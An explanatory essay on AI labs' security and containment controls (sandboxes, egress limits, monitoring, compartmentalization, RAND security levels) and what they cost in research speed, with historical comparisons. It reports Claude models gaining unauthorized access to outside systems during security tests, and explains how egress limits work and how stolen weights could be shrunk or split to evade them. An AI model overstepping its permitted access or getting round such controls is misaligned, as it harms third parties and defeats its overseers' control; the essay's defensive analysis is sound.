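# Security and Containment Controls in AI Labs, and What They Cost in Research Speed

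## What research controls are and how they slow work

Research controls are the rules and technical barriers an AI company uses to limit who and what can reach its models, its computers and the places where it tests new systems. Companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, use these controls to guard against thieves and, increasingly, against the models themselves, which can now write and run code well enough to break into other people's computers. The controls also slow research. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" from its new security standards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Most figures for how much a control slows research come from the lab that imposed it, and many controls have no published figure.

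### One experiment, from idea to result

Suppose a researcher at such a lab thinks a different way of scoring a model's answers would make it better at fixing software bugs. The controls in this example are ones that labs have described or that security specialists and executives have proposed.

She works in the lab's research environment, the clusters, code, data, accounts and tools the lab uses to train and test models. To try her idea, she needs a model to start from, and her colleagues have already pretrained one. Pretraining is the first and most compute-heavy stage of training, in which a model learns from large bodies of data. It produces a file of model weights, the numbers that encode the trained model, so anyone who copies the file has the model.

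OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a service called AccessManager, through which staff request access to sensitive resources. More than one person must approve a request for storage that holds model weights, and the permission expires after a set period unless someone renews it. The alternative is standing access, which an account holds all the time. Standing access is convenient for researchers, but anyone who takes over a researcher's account gets it too.

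Before building anything, a researcher might ask whether another team has already tried the idea. In a lab that practises compartmentalization, where people get only the information they need for their work, those who know may not be allowed to tell her.

Her idea involves reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and earns a reward when it succeeds. She writes an RL environment, which consists of a task (fixing a bug in a program), the tools the model may use, and a scoring rule, such as one point if the repaired program passes its tests. The model then makes thousands of attempts, all of which use inference. Inference means running a trained model, whether for customers, tests or research.

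In each attempt the model writes code that no person has read, so the lab runs it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment for untrusted code or for a model under test. A sandbox is one form of containment, the general term for limits on what a model, or code it writes, can reach or change. Another is egress control, which limits what data may leave a network or how fast. In 2024, OpenAI's policy was to block all outgoing traffic except to internet addresses on an approved list. If the faulty program needs a software library from a site that is not on the list, the task will fail until someone adds the site or copies the library into the sandbox. Automated monitors also check what the model is doing. Monitoring overhead is the extra computing they use as a share of the computing they check.

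If the scores improve, people have to decide whether to repeat the experiment on a larger model. OpenAI wrote in its September 2026 post on research acceleration that decisions to scale, pause or deploy a system still rest with people. At this point a lab may ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe before it begins. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the lab with employee-like access, might examine the same evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation that would provide for such evaluators, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If the larger model works, the lab may start with internal deployment, in which its own staff use the model for their work, often before any public release.

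### Theft, and models out of bounds

The controls in that story guard against two different dangers, and it matters which one a given control is for.

One risk is that people steal the weights or the methods. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, and argue that their theft could save an adversary years of work. Weights and methods need quite different protection. Weights are a very large file, so a slow connection protects them. At one megabit per second, a one-terabyte file (a size chosen for illustration) takes about three months to transfer. But someone can explain a method in a half-hour phone call, or read it over the shoulder of a person working on a train.

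The other danger is that a model acts outside its permitted bounds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. An outside partner had mistakenly left internet access open in the test environment. Anthropic also blamed the models' willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Protecting the model weights from theft would not have prevented these incidents, because the harm did not depend on anyone stealing them.

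Some controls hamper both thieves and escaping models, such as blocking a cluster's outgoing traffic by default, as Anthropic now does. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, treat a misaligned model (one that pursues ends its developers did not intend) as a kind of insider threat. Their document is an early draft of a standard meant to withstand the most capable state intelligence services. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to it, but it is a proposal and does not show what labs do now. Thiergart and colleagues hold that defences against states and misaligned models overlap substantially, which seems right for network barriers but less so for background checks on staff. The draft does not yet contain any measures specific to misaligned models.

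### Five ways controls cost research time

Controls slow research by making researchers wait for approval, using computing power for checks, taking engineers off their work to handle security, stopping ideas from circulating, and keeping researchers from using the newest models. These effects fall on different people, and only some show up in a budget.

Waiting for approval is the most familiar way controls slow research, but there is little data on how long it takes. OpenAI's 2024 account of its approval system gives no waiting times. The total delay depends heavily on how often a researcher has to ask. One approval at the start of a project may take an afternoon, and she can do something else in the meantime. A rule that every new piece of code needs approval would slow her more, because experimental work consists of changing the code, looking at what happened and changing it again. If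 an idea takes ten attempts to get right, she waits ten times. Thiergart and colleagues propose such a rule for what they call weight enclaves, the isolated systems with direct access to the most sensitive weights. Nobody could write code interactively there, and every program would have to pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature before it ran. Operations on the weights would need two people, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

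Computing spent on checks is easier to measure. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the inference it monitored, with wide variation between workloads. If total computing is fixed, this overhead reduces monitored work by about a sixth, because 20 of every 120 units go to monitoring. Research as a whole need not slow by a sixth. The estimate covers only the inference that OpenAI monitors, and the company has not said what share of its computing that is. The loss of computing would also affect a lab short of good ideas or staff less than one short of chips.

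Security work also takes staff away from other projects. In spring 2026 Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and researchers rotated out of pretraining and RL to help with security and safeguards. Anthropic did not say how many researchers moved, which is the figure that would bear on research speed. Much of what the company gave up by moving the product engineers was new features. Later in the year, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic began moving more than 100 further employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. Such transfers slow other work most at the beginning and should slow it less once the new defences exist, whereas monitoring overhead continues for as long as the monitors run.

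The slowdown from ideas that no longer circulate is the hardest to see, because a researcher who never hears of a colleague's result does not know she has missed anything, and neither does the colleague. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection for methods, each matched to a stronger adversary. They expect little burden at the two lowest levels, where teams informally limit sensitive work to those who need it. The constraints become noticeable at the third level, designed against criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, where the lab sets up formal compartments and lists who may enter each. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and the measures include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that the ban on working across compartments is particularly hard on AI research,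 since researchers often need to combine insights from several areas.

These are expert judgments, and nobody in the study measured a slowdown. Most of the workshop's 20 participants came from security fields, and only one counted AI research as an area of expertise, so most of the people estimating the burden would not bear it themselves. Participants generally didn't dispute that strong security was needed or that it would be burdensome. They disagreed about whether the protection justified the burden in a particular organization.

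Finally, a lab may delay its own researchers' use of a new model. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). How much this slows research depends on how much the new model would have helped. If it would have raised researchers' output by 10% (an invented figure), the lab would lose about a day and a half of work. The same wait will slow research more as models take over more of it.

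### Two ways controls save time

A lab that has an incident usually cannot tell right away which of its other systems share the flaw, so it stops more work than the incident affected. After the incidents with its Claude models, Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own internal tests. It had found that the tests relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A second layer might have kept the models from reaching the outside systems and allowed the tests to continue. Avoiding such a stoppage is probably the larger of the two savings, but a lab can only estimate it because it cannot observe a stoppage that didn't happen.

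The saving in approvals is easier to observe. If a model cannot reach anything valuable, nobody needs to vet each of its actions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports the effect of putting a sandbox around Claude Code, the company's tool for writing software with a model. The tool had been asking permission before most operations. Inside the sandbox, the model could change files in its working directory freely and connect only to approved servers, and permission prompts fell by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. The prompts had not added much safety either. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users had approved about 93% of them, and that people paid less attention to each prompt the more of them they saw. Whether users approved so many through inattention or because most requests were harmless, the prompts were a poor use of a programmer's time.

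The 84% is Anthropic's own figure for a product it sells, and it measures prompts, not working hours. Some prompts take only a second to dismiss, so the saving in hours could be far smaller. Boundaries also cause problems. Anthropic first ran all of another product, Claude Cowork, inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer sealed off from the real one), and whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable. The company's security customers also complained, because the virtual machine blocked their monitoring software.

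The principle still carries over to research. Thiergart and colleagues set strict rules for weight enclaves but would let experiments run without full human review elsewhere on the lab's internal network, provided they stay in confined environments with few privileges. The strict controls on the small enclaves are meant to allow faster work on the rest of the network. Whether they would depends on how much research can be done without touching the weights directly.

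### A break-even sum

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a control slows all of a lab's work by 5%. Over a year, the lab loses 0.05 × 365, or about 18 days of research. The control saves research time overall only if it prevents more than 18 days of expected stoppages a year.

"Expect" here means the chance of a stoppage multiplied by its length. If the control cuts the yearly chance of a 90-day shutdown from 30% to 10%, it saves 0.20 × 90 = 18 days, about as many as the lab loses to the 5% slowdown. A stoppage that halts only half the work counts for half its length. Narrow controls are easier to justify because they slow less of the work. If the 5% slowdown affects only a fifth of the lab's work, the lab loses less than four days a year, which a modest reduction in risk will offset.

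The lab can estimate the 5% by comparing teams or timing approvals. It has much less evidence for the 30% and the 10%, because serious incidents are rare and the models change between them. Two managers who agree on how much the control slows work could therefore still disagree about whether to use it.

The break-even test also includes only research time. It leaves out the damage to another organization when a model breaks into its computers. It also leaves out theft, which has no natural equivalent in lost days because a lab cannot recall copied weights the way it can restart a stopped training run. A control against theft might therefore be worth having even if it fails the test every year.

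The sum also counts every research day equally. A control that delays work on making models more capable may give safety researchers time to catch up, while one that delays safety research may put them further behind, and a general slowdown does some of each. Labs have some choice over which research to delay. When OpenAI rebuilt its research environment in August 2026, it moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first. But the strictest controls tend to apply closest to the model weights, where some safety research has to happen. Thiergart and colleagues place mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, inside the weight enclaves, where a researcher could not try out a line of code until it had been tested and signed.

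## 1940s to 2010s: what guarded research cost in other fields

AI labs have published few measurements of how much their controls slow research. Governments have put research under secrecy and safety rules since the 1940s, and economists or auditors later tried to estimate the burden of some of those rules. They had to rely on comparisons, usually between the years before and after a rule took effect, and other things changed in those years too.

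### The Manhattan Project

The Nuclear Museum notes that General Leslie Groves, the army officer who ran the American effort to build an atomic bomb, insisted on strict compartmentalization. He wanted to keep the bomb secret, and he also thought the rule saved time by keeping people on their own tasks. His orders were to save every day he could, and anyone who saw something that might delay the project by even a day was supposed to telephone him directly.

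The physicist Leo Szilard complained that the rule separating people on the same project delayed the work, since people who held different parts of an answer could not put them together. He was not against secrecy as such, and before the army took over he had pressed his fellow physicists not to publish their uranium results. By the time of his complaint he was a frustrated man on the edge of the work, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a history from the US Energy Department, and Groves suspected that he might even be an enemy agent. I would therefore not rely on either man's account of how much the rule slowed the work.

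Inside the fence at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, director J. Robert Oppenheimer instead kept discussion open among the scientists and held a regular colloquium on the laboratory's problems. They designed and built the weapons almost from scratch in under three years (Goldberg, 1995, *Groves and the Scientists*). We can't tell how much the openness contributed, because there was no compartmentalized version of the laboratory to compare it with.

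Goldberg also points out that Groves saw the scientists' work as one of many critical components. A bomb needed uranium or plutonium, which took enormous plants to produce. If the designers had to wait for material anyway, slower discussion might not have delayed the bomb. Likewise, slower discussion might not delay a lab whose experiments are waiting for chips.

Openness also weakened security. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. The fence did not stop him because he was authorized to work inside it. OpenAI later built compartments of its own, but the Manhattan Project provides no figure for how much such compartments slow research or how much they improve security.

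### Secret patents

Patents normally give inventors a temporary exclusive right to an invention in exchange for publishing it. During the Second World War, the US patent office issued secrecy orders on about 11,200 applications, which halted their examination and forbade the inventors to disclose their work or file abroad. According to NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation*, the orders were meant to keep war-related inventions from America's enemies. Radar, electronics and synthetic materials received the most orders. The office lifted nearly all the orders together when the war ended.

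The economist Daniel Gross (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used these orders to study how secrecy affects invention. Because the office lifted the orders together, how long an invention stayed secret depended heavily on when the inventor had filed. An application from 1940 could have stayed secret for up to five years, but one from 1945 for only months. *Fact of the Week* (2019), from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports from an earlier version of the study that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations from later patents than those filed in 1940. Economists use citations as a rough measure of how much later inventors built on an invention.

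The 15% difference in citations is weak evidence on its own. Inventions from 1945 were five years more advanced, and they may have suited the postwar market better for reasons unrelated to secrecy. The difference also doesn't mean that research ran 15% faster or slower.

Gross also found that firms that had received secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the affected classes, the categories into which the patent office sorts technology, until at least 1960. The orders fell on military technology, which firms had reason to leave when the war ended. That would explain such a lasting shift less well, since the military was buying plenty of radar and electronics in 1960. The 2019 version, *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, reports that secrecy appears to have reduced and delayed follow-on invention and lowered the number of newcomers who patented. It also seems to have kept the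 technology out of public view, as intended.

Only some of this applies to a company guarding its own methods. A secrecy order stopped an inventor from getting a patent and made the invention harder to sell, while an AI lab can use a secret method in its own products. The loss of follow-on invention is more relevant. Outsiders bear much of that loss when a lab hides a method from them, and the lab has no reason to count it, but the lab bears the loss itself when it hides the method from its own staff.

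### The 2004 stand-down at Los Alamos

In 2004, Los Alamos stopped nearly all its work because of a security scare and an accident. The fullest account is *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

On July 7, 2004, staff reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later a laser partially blinded a student who was not wearing eye protection. Laboratory officials told GAO that in both cases employees had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what they had done. Reportable safety, security and environmental incidents had also risen, from 81 in fiscal year 2002 to 98 in the year to June 2004. On July 16 the director suspended all activities except those he designated as critical.

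The disks had never existed. SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* reports that someone had signed an inventory sheet listing them without taking an inventory, and that an accurate sheet might have resolved the matter quickly. The director might have stopped work anyway because of the student's injury and the trend in incidents. Still, when a control depends on records, an incorrect record can halt research.

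The stand-down lasted longer for riskier work. The laboratory sorted 384 activities by risk. The 341 low-risk ones (89%), such as office work and unclassified computing, were all free to resume by August 18, within five weeks of the order. Most of the 25 moderately hazardous activities restarted between the end of August and November, and most of the 18 most hazardous between October and February. The last work returned to normal on May 27, 2005, more than ten months after the order. Although most activities could resume quickly, the nuclear weapons programs relied heavily on the hazardous facilities that stayed shut longest.

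The laboratory put the cost at $121 million, while the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees it, put it at $370 million. GAO explains much of the gap with a hypothetical unit that spends $10,000 a day on labour, 40% of it on low-risk work. Once the low-risk work resumed, the laboratory counted $6,000 a day as lost, while NNSA counted all $10,000 until the unit's last activity restarted. NNSA also added a full share of administrative costs, $154 million in all.

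NNSA called its own figure an upper bound. GAO found that the laboratory's figure was too low and that nobody could work out the right one, because the laboratory had not recorded how many hours its staff spent on the stand-down. When NNSA asked it to reconstruct those hours back to October 2004, the laboratory replied that this would take more than 16,000 staff hours and $1.6 million. Los Alamos cost about $2 billion a year to run, so the laboratory's estimate equals roughly three weeks of its total spending and NNSA's equals roughly ten.

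The research delays are more informative than the dollar cost, since the laboratory would have paid most of those salaries anyway. Experimental programs reported delays to 10 of their 28 milestones due in fiscal year 2004. The refurbishment of the W76, a navy warhead, entered its production phase three months late. Sandia, another weapons laboratory, could not build 300 planned components because they needed a part that Los Alamos supplied.

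Yet program managers told GAO that almost all programs had recovered by the end of September 2005, and the nuclear weapons program changed only one major delivery date. They recovered partly by working overtime, dropping less vital tests and giving scientists less time to analyse results. The tests went well, so the other delivery dates held and the delay seems to have done little harm. If a test had gone badly, there would have been little time to redesign anything. The managers were also reporting on their own programs.

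Exceptions to the stand-down also limited delays and expense. The laboratory was allowed to ship a test assembly of nuclear fuel to France, and officials said that holding it back would have caused a delay of several years and cost another $1 billion. One facility for experiments with nuclear materials had stopped work a week before the stand-down because of separate problems, so it is hard to say how much of the later delay was due to the laboratory-wide order.

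The evidence that the stand-down made the laboratory safer is mixed. Staff identified more than 3,400 safety and security concerns, over 400 of which they had to fix before restarting. But Los Alamos reported at least three serious safety incidents after the stand-down began. In one, an employee was hospitalized after inhaling acid fumes and didn't tell management for seven weeks.

The Energy Department gave its other sites a much narrower order, to stop classified work with removable disks and drives until they had counted them. Those sites reported a total of $13.2 million in costs, mostly estimates that GAO could not verify. The comparison is loose because they were not also repairing a laboratory's whole approach to safety, but the difference in cost is large.

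### Dangerous pathogens after 2001

In 1995 an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group ordered plague bacteria by mail using a fake letterhead, and no law prevented him from having them. Congress responded with rules on shipping dangerous pathogens. After the anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five of them, Congress required laboratories to register any "select agent", a pathogen or toxin on an official list, and required the government to clear each person who would handle one.

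Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, tried to measure the effect of the new laws by counting papers on anthrax and Ebola per million dollars of funding. They did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover. The figures below come from Morse (2015), *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, except for the last column, which is calculated from the other two.

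| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues reported no such steep decline for *Klebsiella*. If Morse's figures are right, *Klebsiella* still saw some decline, so part of the rising cost was not due to the rules. Adjusting for the *Klebsiella* trend leaves anthrax papers about 3.7 times as expensive as they would otherwise have been, and Ebola papers about 1.5 times as expensive.

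Even those numbers probably overstate how much the rules held back research, because government funding for the field was growing rapidly at the same time. The main federal funder's budget for biodefense research rose from $200 million in 2001 to an average of $1.6 billion a year from 2004, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. When funding grows eightfold, papers per dollar can easily fall without any new rules, because good projects do not multiply that quickly and results take years to appear. Morse adds that the study did not account for the kind of research being done or the expense of animal work in high-containment laboratories, and that universities were charging more of their researchers' salaries to grants. These objections are fair, though Morse is not a disinterested critic, since he helped design the first version of the rules.

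The rules did take money and time from research, though. Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that researchers told Elizabeth Casman, who co-wrote the study, that research money was paying for cameras, guards and walls. Some told her the paperwork had doubled the time their work took. Lisa Hensley, an army virologist, told Grant that clearance for the highest-security laboratory took her about a month in 1998. By 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months just to enter the lower-security laboratory used for training. That is one person's account, and the army had added rules of its own.

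After the laws passed, total output rose, more institutions joined the field, and American researchers published more with foreign colleagues on Ebola. Foreign co-authorship shrank in one part of anthrax research, oddly the part that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. Grant quotes Casman describing a wider drop in international work than the study's abstract supports. New scientists entered the field, but many did not stay, and the *Klebsiella* field had no such turnover. Morse suggests that some of those who left may have been graduate students who finished and moved on.

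It is much harder to say whether the rules prevented an attack. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories filed 727 reports of losses or accidental releases, none of which involved theft, and investigators confirmed one lost shipment out of 3,412 transfers. There is no good count from before the rules for comparison. Someone with microbiological training could also isolate many of the listed pathogens from nature. In one survey Morse cites, 93% of researchers said these agents should be regulated.

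Researchers had better grounds for complaint about how broadly the rules applied. For years the same controls covered every listed agent, however dangerous. In 2010 the president ordered officials to identify the most dangerous agents, and a panel chose 13 for stricter security. As late as 2018, *Opportunity Cost Case Studies*, a set of studies of the pathogen rules, found little if any quantitative data on indirect effects such as lost staff and knowledge.

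### Limits of the comparison with AI labs

During the stand-down, the Los Alamos supercomputers kept running and other laboratories could use them, but Los Alamos's own scientists had to stay off classified computing until mid-September. An AI lab can restrict work more selectively, for example by removing one experiment's network access without stopping others. Once it has built a good sandbox, it can also copy it to a hundred projects at little expense, whereas a virus laboratory needs its own walls and guards at every site. My guess is therefore that the pathogen figures overstate the day-to-day burden of containment on an AI lab.

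Copying also repeats any mistake, and a lab that finds one may face something closer to the Los Alamos stand-down.

The other big difference is that models now do part of the research. Unlike anthrax bacteria, a model under study may also be writing code for other projects, so suspending it takes labour away from work that was never dangerous. Scientists kept out of the hazardous facilities at Los Alamos wrote papers and caught up on deferred projects. Researchers who lose access to their best model can do the same, but more slowly than usual.

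## 2023 to 2025: protecting model weights and research secrets from theft

The first controls at AI labs targeted human thieves. In March 2023 Meta's language model LLaMA, which the company had shared only with approved researchers, appeared online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed that one of its models had leaked too. Neither company could reverse its leak. RAND judged in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that at least one of the two models, and perhaps both, had been among the best at the time.

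Stealing a model is far cheaper than making one. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model might cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). A thief can also run a stolen model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, told VentureBeat that he worried most about later models, which he thought could plausibly matter a great deal to national security within two years (*Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*).

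In late 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a policy promising stronger precautions for more dangerous models. RAND said such policies had not yet set out concrete security plans, and offered a rough blueprint in its report.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from companies building the most capable models. It sorted attackers by the people, time and money they could put into one operation, then listed the minimum measures a lab would probably need to stop each kind. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same attacker definitions in their later report on research methods.

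| Level | Attackers it should stop | Budget per operation, up to | Examples of measures for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | $1,000 | Multifactor login, a log of who opened the weights |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security tests |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal staff | $1 million | No direct reading of weights, two people to approve sensitive code |
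| 4 | Routine operations by leading state services | $10 million | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers of defence |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion | Weights on a network with no outside connection (except for production use), eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed on the first two levels, which are mostly good ordinary practice, but some labs may not have reached the second. In *Security*, a talk the research organization FAR.AI published after the RAND report, the speaker said that labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, but expected this to become rarer.

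Researchers would start to notice the restrictions at level 3. At level 2, a researcher may copy the weights to another server that follows the same rules and experiment there. At level 3, she can't copy the weights, and she can't read them directly even if she is authorized to use them. RAND suggests several ways for her to work within these limits. She can use functions vetted by the security team, such as one that sends inputs through the model and another that passes back the signals needed for reinforcement learning. She can run any code she likes on a server that sends data out only at a very low rate. Or she can work in a sealed room with an isolated network, where she may do anything with the weights but may not carry a storage device in or out.

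Vetted functions are convenient when the research fits them, but they need careful vetting because harmless-looking code can give away the whole model. For example, someone could extract every weight by repeatedly calling a function that returns one weight on request. A lot of research also does not fit these functions. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying models' internal workings, meet none of its conditions because they give the user full access to the weights. A lab would have to rebuild those tools or move their users into the sealed room.

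RAND would admit at most 50 people to that room. It would let 100 use the server with limited output, and 20 copy the weights. Security staff would review sensitive actions before they went ahead, which RAND says may cause significant delay. Some of the experts thought that weights could never be secure unless a lab brought the number of people with access down to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Better interfaces would ease the disagreement, because people who can do their jobs through a vetted function do not need fuller access.

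At level 4, RAND expects significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience and efficiency than at lower levels. The lab stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, which may mean changing how it sets up its data centres. At level 5, the lab strongly prioritises security over keeping systems running. For example, if a critical system fails, engineers are not allowed to plug an outside device into the isolated network to find the fault.

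RAND said in 2024 that achieving level 5 was "currently not possible". Labs would need equipment that did not yet exist and probably help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The measures likely to do most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture were the most controversial, and estimates of their drawbacks and benefits varied widely. In 2026, Thiergart and colleagues drafted a standard for level 5 and called for "productivity-optimised" data-centre security.

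### How egress control works

Egress controls can limit how fast data leaves a network, which makes large weight files slow to steal. Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes and a thief has already taken over a machine that can read them. At 10 megabytes a second, copying them out takes about 2.3 days. At 100 kilobytes a second, it takes about 231 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice.

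However, a thief may not need the whole file. RAND warns that a model can still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight, so if the lab stores 16, a thief could copy a quarter of the data. Many models also consist of partly separate sub-networks, and RAND thinks that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities.

| What leaves the network | Size | Time at 10 megabytes a second | Time at 100 kilobytes a second |
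|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 2 terabytes | 2.3 days | 231 days |
| Same weights at 4 bits each | 500 gigabytes | 14 hours | 58 days |
| A quarter of the 4-bit weights | 125 gigabytes | 3.5 hours | 14 days |
| A researcher's record of the model's internal activity (invented size) | 50 gigabytes | 83 minutes | 5.8 days |

Stealing the weights may therefore take two weeks rather than 231 days. RAND advises labs to assume that the effective size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than their actual size. The limit also has to cover the whole system, because a thief who controls ten machines that can each send 100 kilobytes a second gets the full file in 23 days.

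As the last row of the table shows, the limit also slows research, because the network cannot easily distinguish a researcher's 50 gigabytes of results from 50 gigabytes of stolen weights. RAND's own example is far stricter than 100 kilobytes a second. It would keep total output below about 1% of the weights' size per year, for instance by limiting a server to 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, the full file would take about 570 years to transfer and the researcher's results about 14.

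RAND proposes letting each approved researcher take perhaps 1 gigabyte of data out of the secure system each month, with a hard limit on the number of accounts that can do so. It estimates that a person can read at most about 100 bits a second, or around 8 megabytes over a month of eight-hour working days, so the quota is more than a hundred times what a researcher could read. It would hardly bother someone who does her analysis inside the system and takes out a few charts, but it would badly hamper someone whose software runs elsewhere and needs the raw data. The experts argued heatedly about such limits, perhaps because they had different kinds of work in mind. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that need not interfere much with legitimate work, while others said they were ineffective and would severely harm it.

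Some large transfers are unavoidable, because a lab opening a new data centre can't wait 231 days for the model to arrive. RAND would allow a full copy only when several people approve it, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. The lab would also fix the number of copies in advance and keep a record. An obvious way for a thief to take the model is to disguise the theft as one of these exceptions. If researchers need an exception every day, approvers will have trouble spotting a suspicious request, so a low transfer limit works best where most of the analysis can be done without moving data out.

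### Anthropic's ASL-3 measures

In May 2025 Anthropic said it had begun to limit outgoing data in this way. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger protection once a model crosses certain thresholds, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic activated the protections for that threshold, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it launched Claude Opus 4. The company had not determined that the model needed them but could no longer rule it out, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

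The shorter announcement, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, describes more than 100 security controls. Two people have to authorize access to the weights, changes to systems go through stricter checks, and staff computers run only programs on an approved list. Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary". It expected to tighten them until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. These early limits were much less strict than the restricted clusters the company turned to late in 2026.

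To set the limits, Anthropic had to find out what data was flowing out of its internal systems, and it said this also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. The announcement has no estimate of how much research time the controls took. Researchers presumably have to wait for approval before using an unapproved program on their laptops, but it is unknown how often this happened or how long they waited.

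On May 14, eight days before the launch, Anthropic also narrowed the range of thieves the standard was supposed to stop, in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The previous version had covered theft by the company's own employees, except highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights.

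That definition depends on a person's job and has little to do with sophistication, and many jobs might qualify at a company that trains and runs models. Outsiders could not tell what share of the staff the change excluded. RAND's level 3, by contrast, explicitly includes a disloyal senior researcher among the people a lab should be able to stop. Much of its burden on research comes from restricting the people who work with the weights.

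The change is partly defensible, because a company that cannot yet stop a trusted employee from stealing its model should not claim that it can. Anthropic also said it would keep improving its defences against the more sophisticated insiders it had left out of the standard. But it made the change shortly before the stricter requirement would have applied, which made the commitment much less useful as a constraint. The requirement never applied to any model, so Anthropic never had to meet it and nobody learned how much it would have slowed research. Anyone predicting the burden of a future security rule should allow for the chance that the lab will rewrite it shortly before it applies.

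### Information tenting at OpenAI

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had been limiting what employees could learn about one another's work, a practice the company called "information tenting". Staff developing o1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering, had to check that a colleague was in the same tent before discussing the project in shared parts of the office. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI kept much of its proprietary technology on offline systems and blocked internet connections unless someone had approved them.

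These measures interfere with research in different ways. A blocked connection is mostly a nuisance the first time, because once someone approves a site, other researchers can use it too. An offline system is more awkward because everything researchers want to use has to be brought in. Tenting restricts conversations, and nobody can list in advance which ones will be useful.

The evidence that tenting slowed collaboration comes from unnamed people. One person close to the company told the Financial Times that the rules had become very tight and that staff had access either to everything or to nothing. The same person said OpenAI had later begun letting more people into the particular projects they needed, which suggests the company found its first rules too strict. This account is believable evidence of friction, but it doesn't show how much time was lost. OpenAI released an early version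 of o1, which was developed under tenting, in September 2024, and there was no open version of the project to compare it with.

The report is also unreliable about when OpenAI adopted some of these controls. OpenAI had described its policy of blocking outgoing connections a year earlier, so at least that control was not a response to events in 2025.

### Why ideas are harder to guard than files

RAND's 2024 report focused on protecting model weights rather than research methods because weights were easier to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop on protecting research methods in May 2025 and published their report in 2026.

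A lab can keep its weights on a few servers and monitor those servers, but a training method is spread across code, design documents, messages to colleagues and the memories of a dozen people. More valuable methods don't tend to be larger or easier to defend. Workshop participants thought that even an idea like the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak through a casual conversation at a party.

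Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal research methods, most of them carried over from the work on weights. The new ones include drawing secrets out of an employee in conversation and learning from people who have left. Experts judged that even the weakest attackers could use several routes, including exposed passwords and former employees. AI systems add another route, because a coding assistant that can search all of a lab's code may show one team's secrets to another without anyone deciding to share them.

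### One question at five levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main remedy is compartmentalization, which they illustrate with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has found a recipe for training models with much less computing power, and she needs to know how well it works with different mixtures of data.

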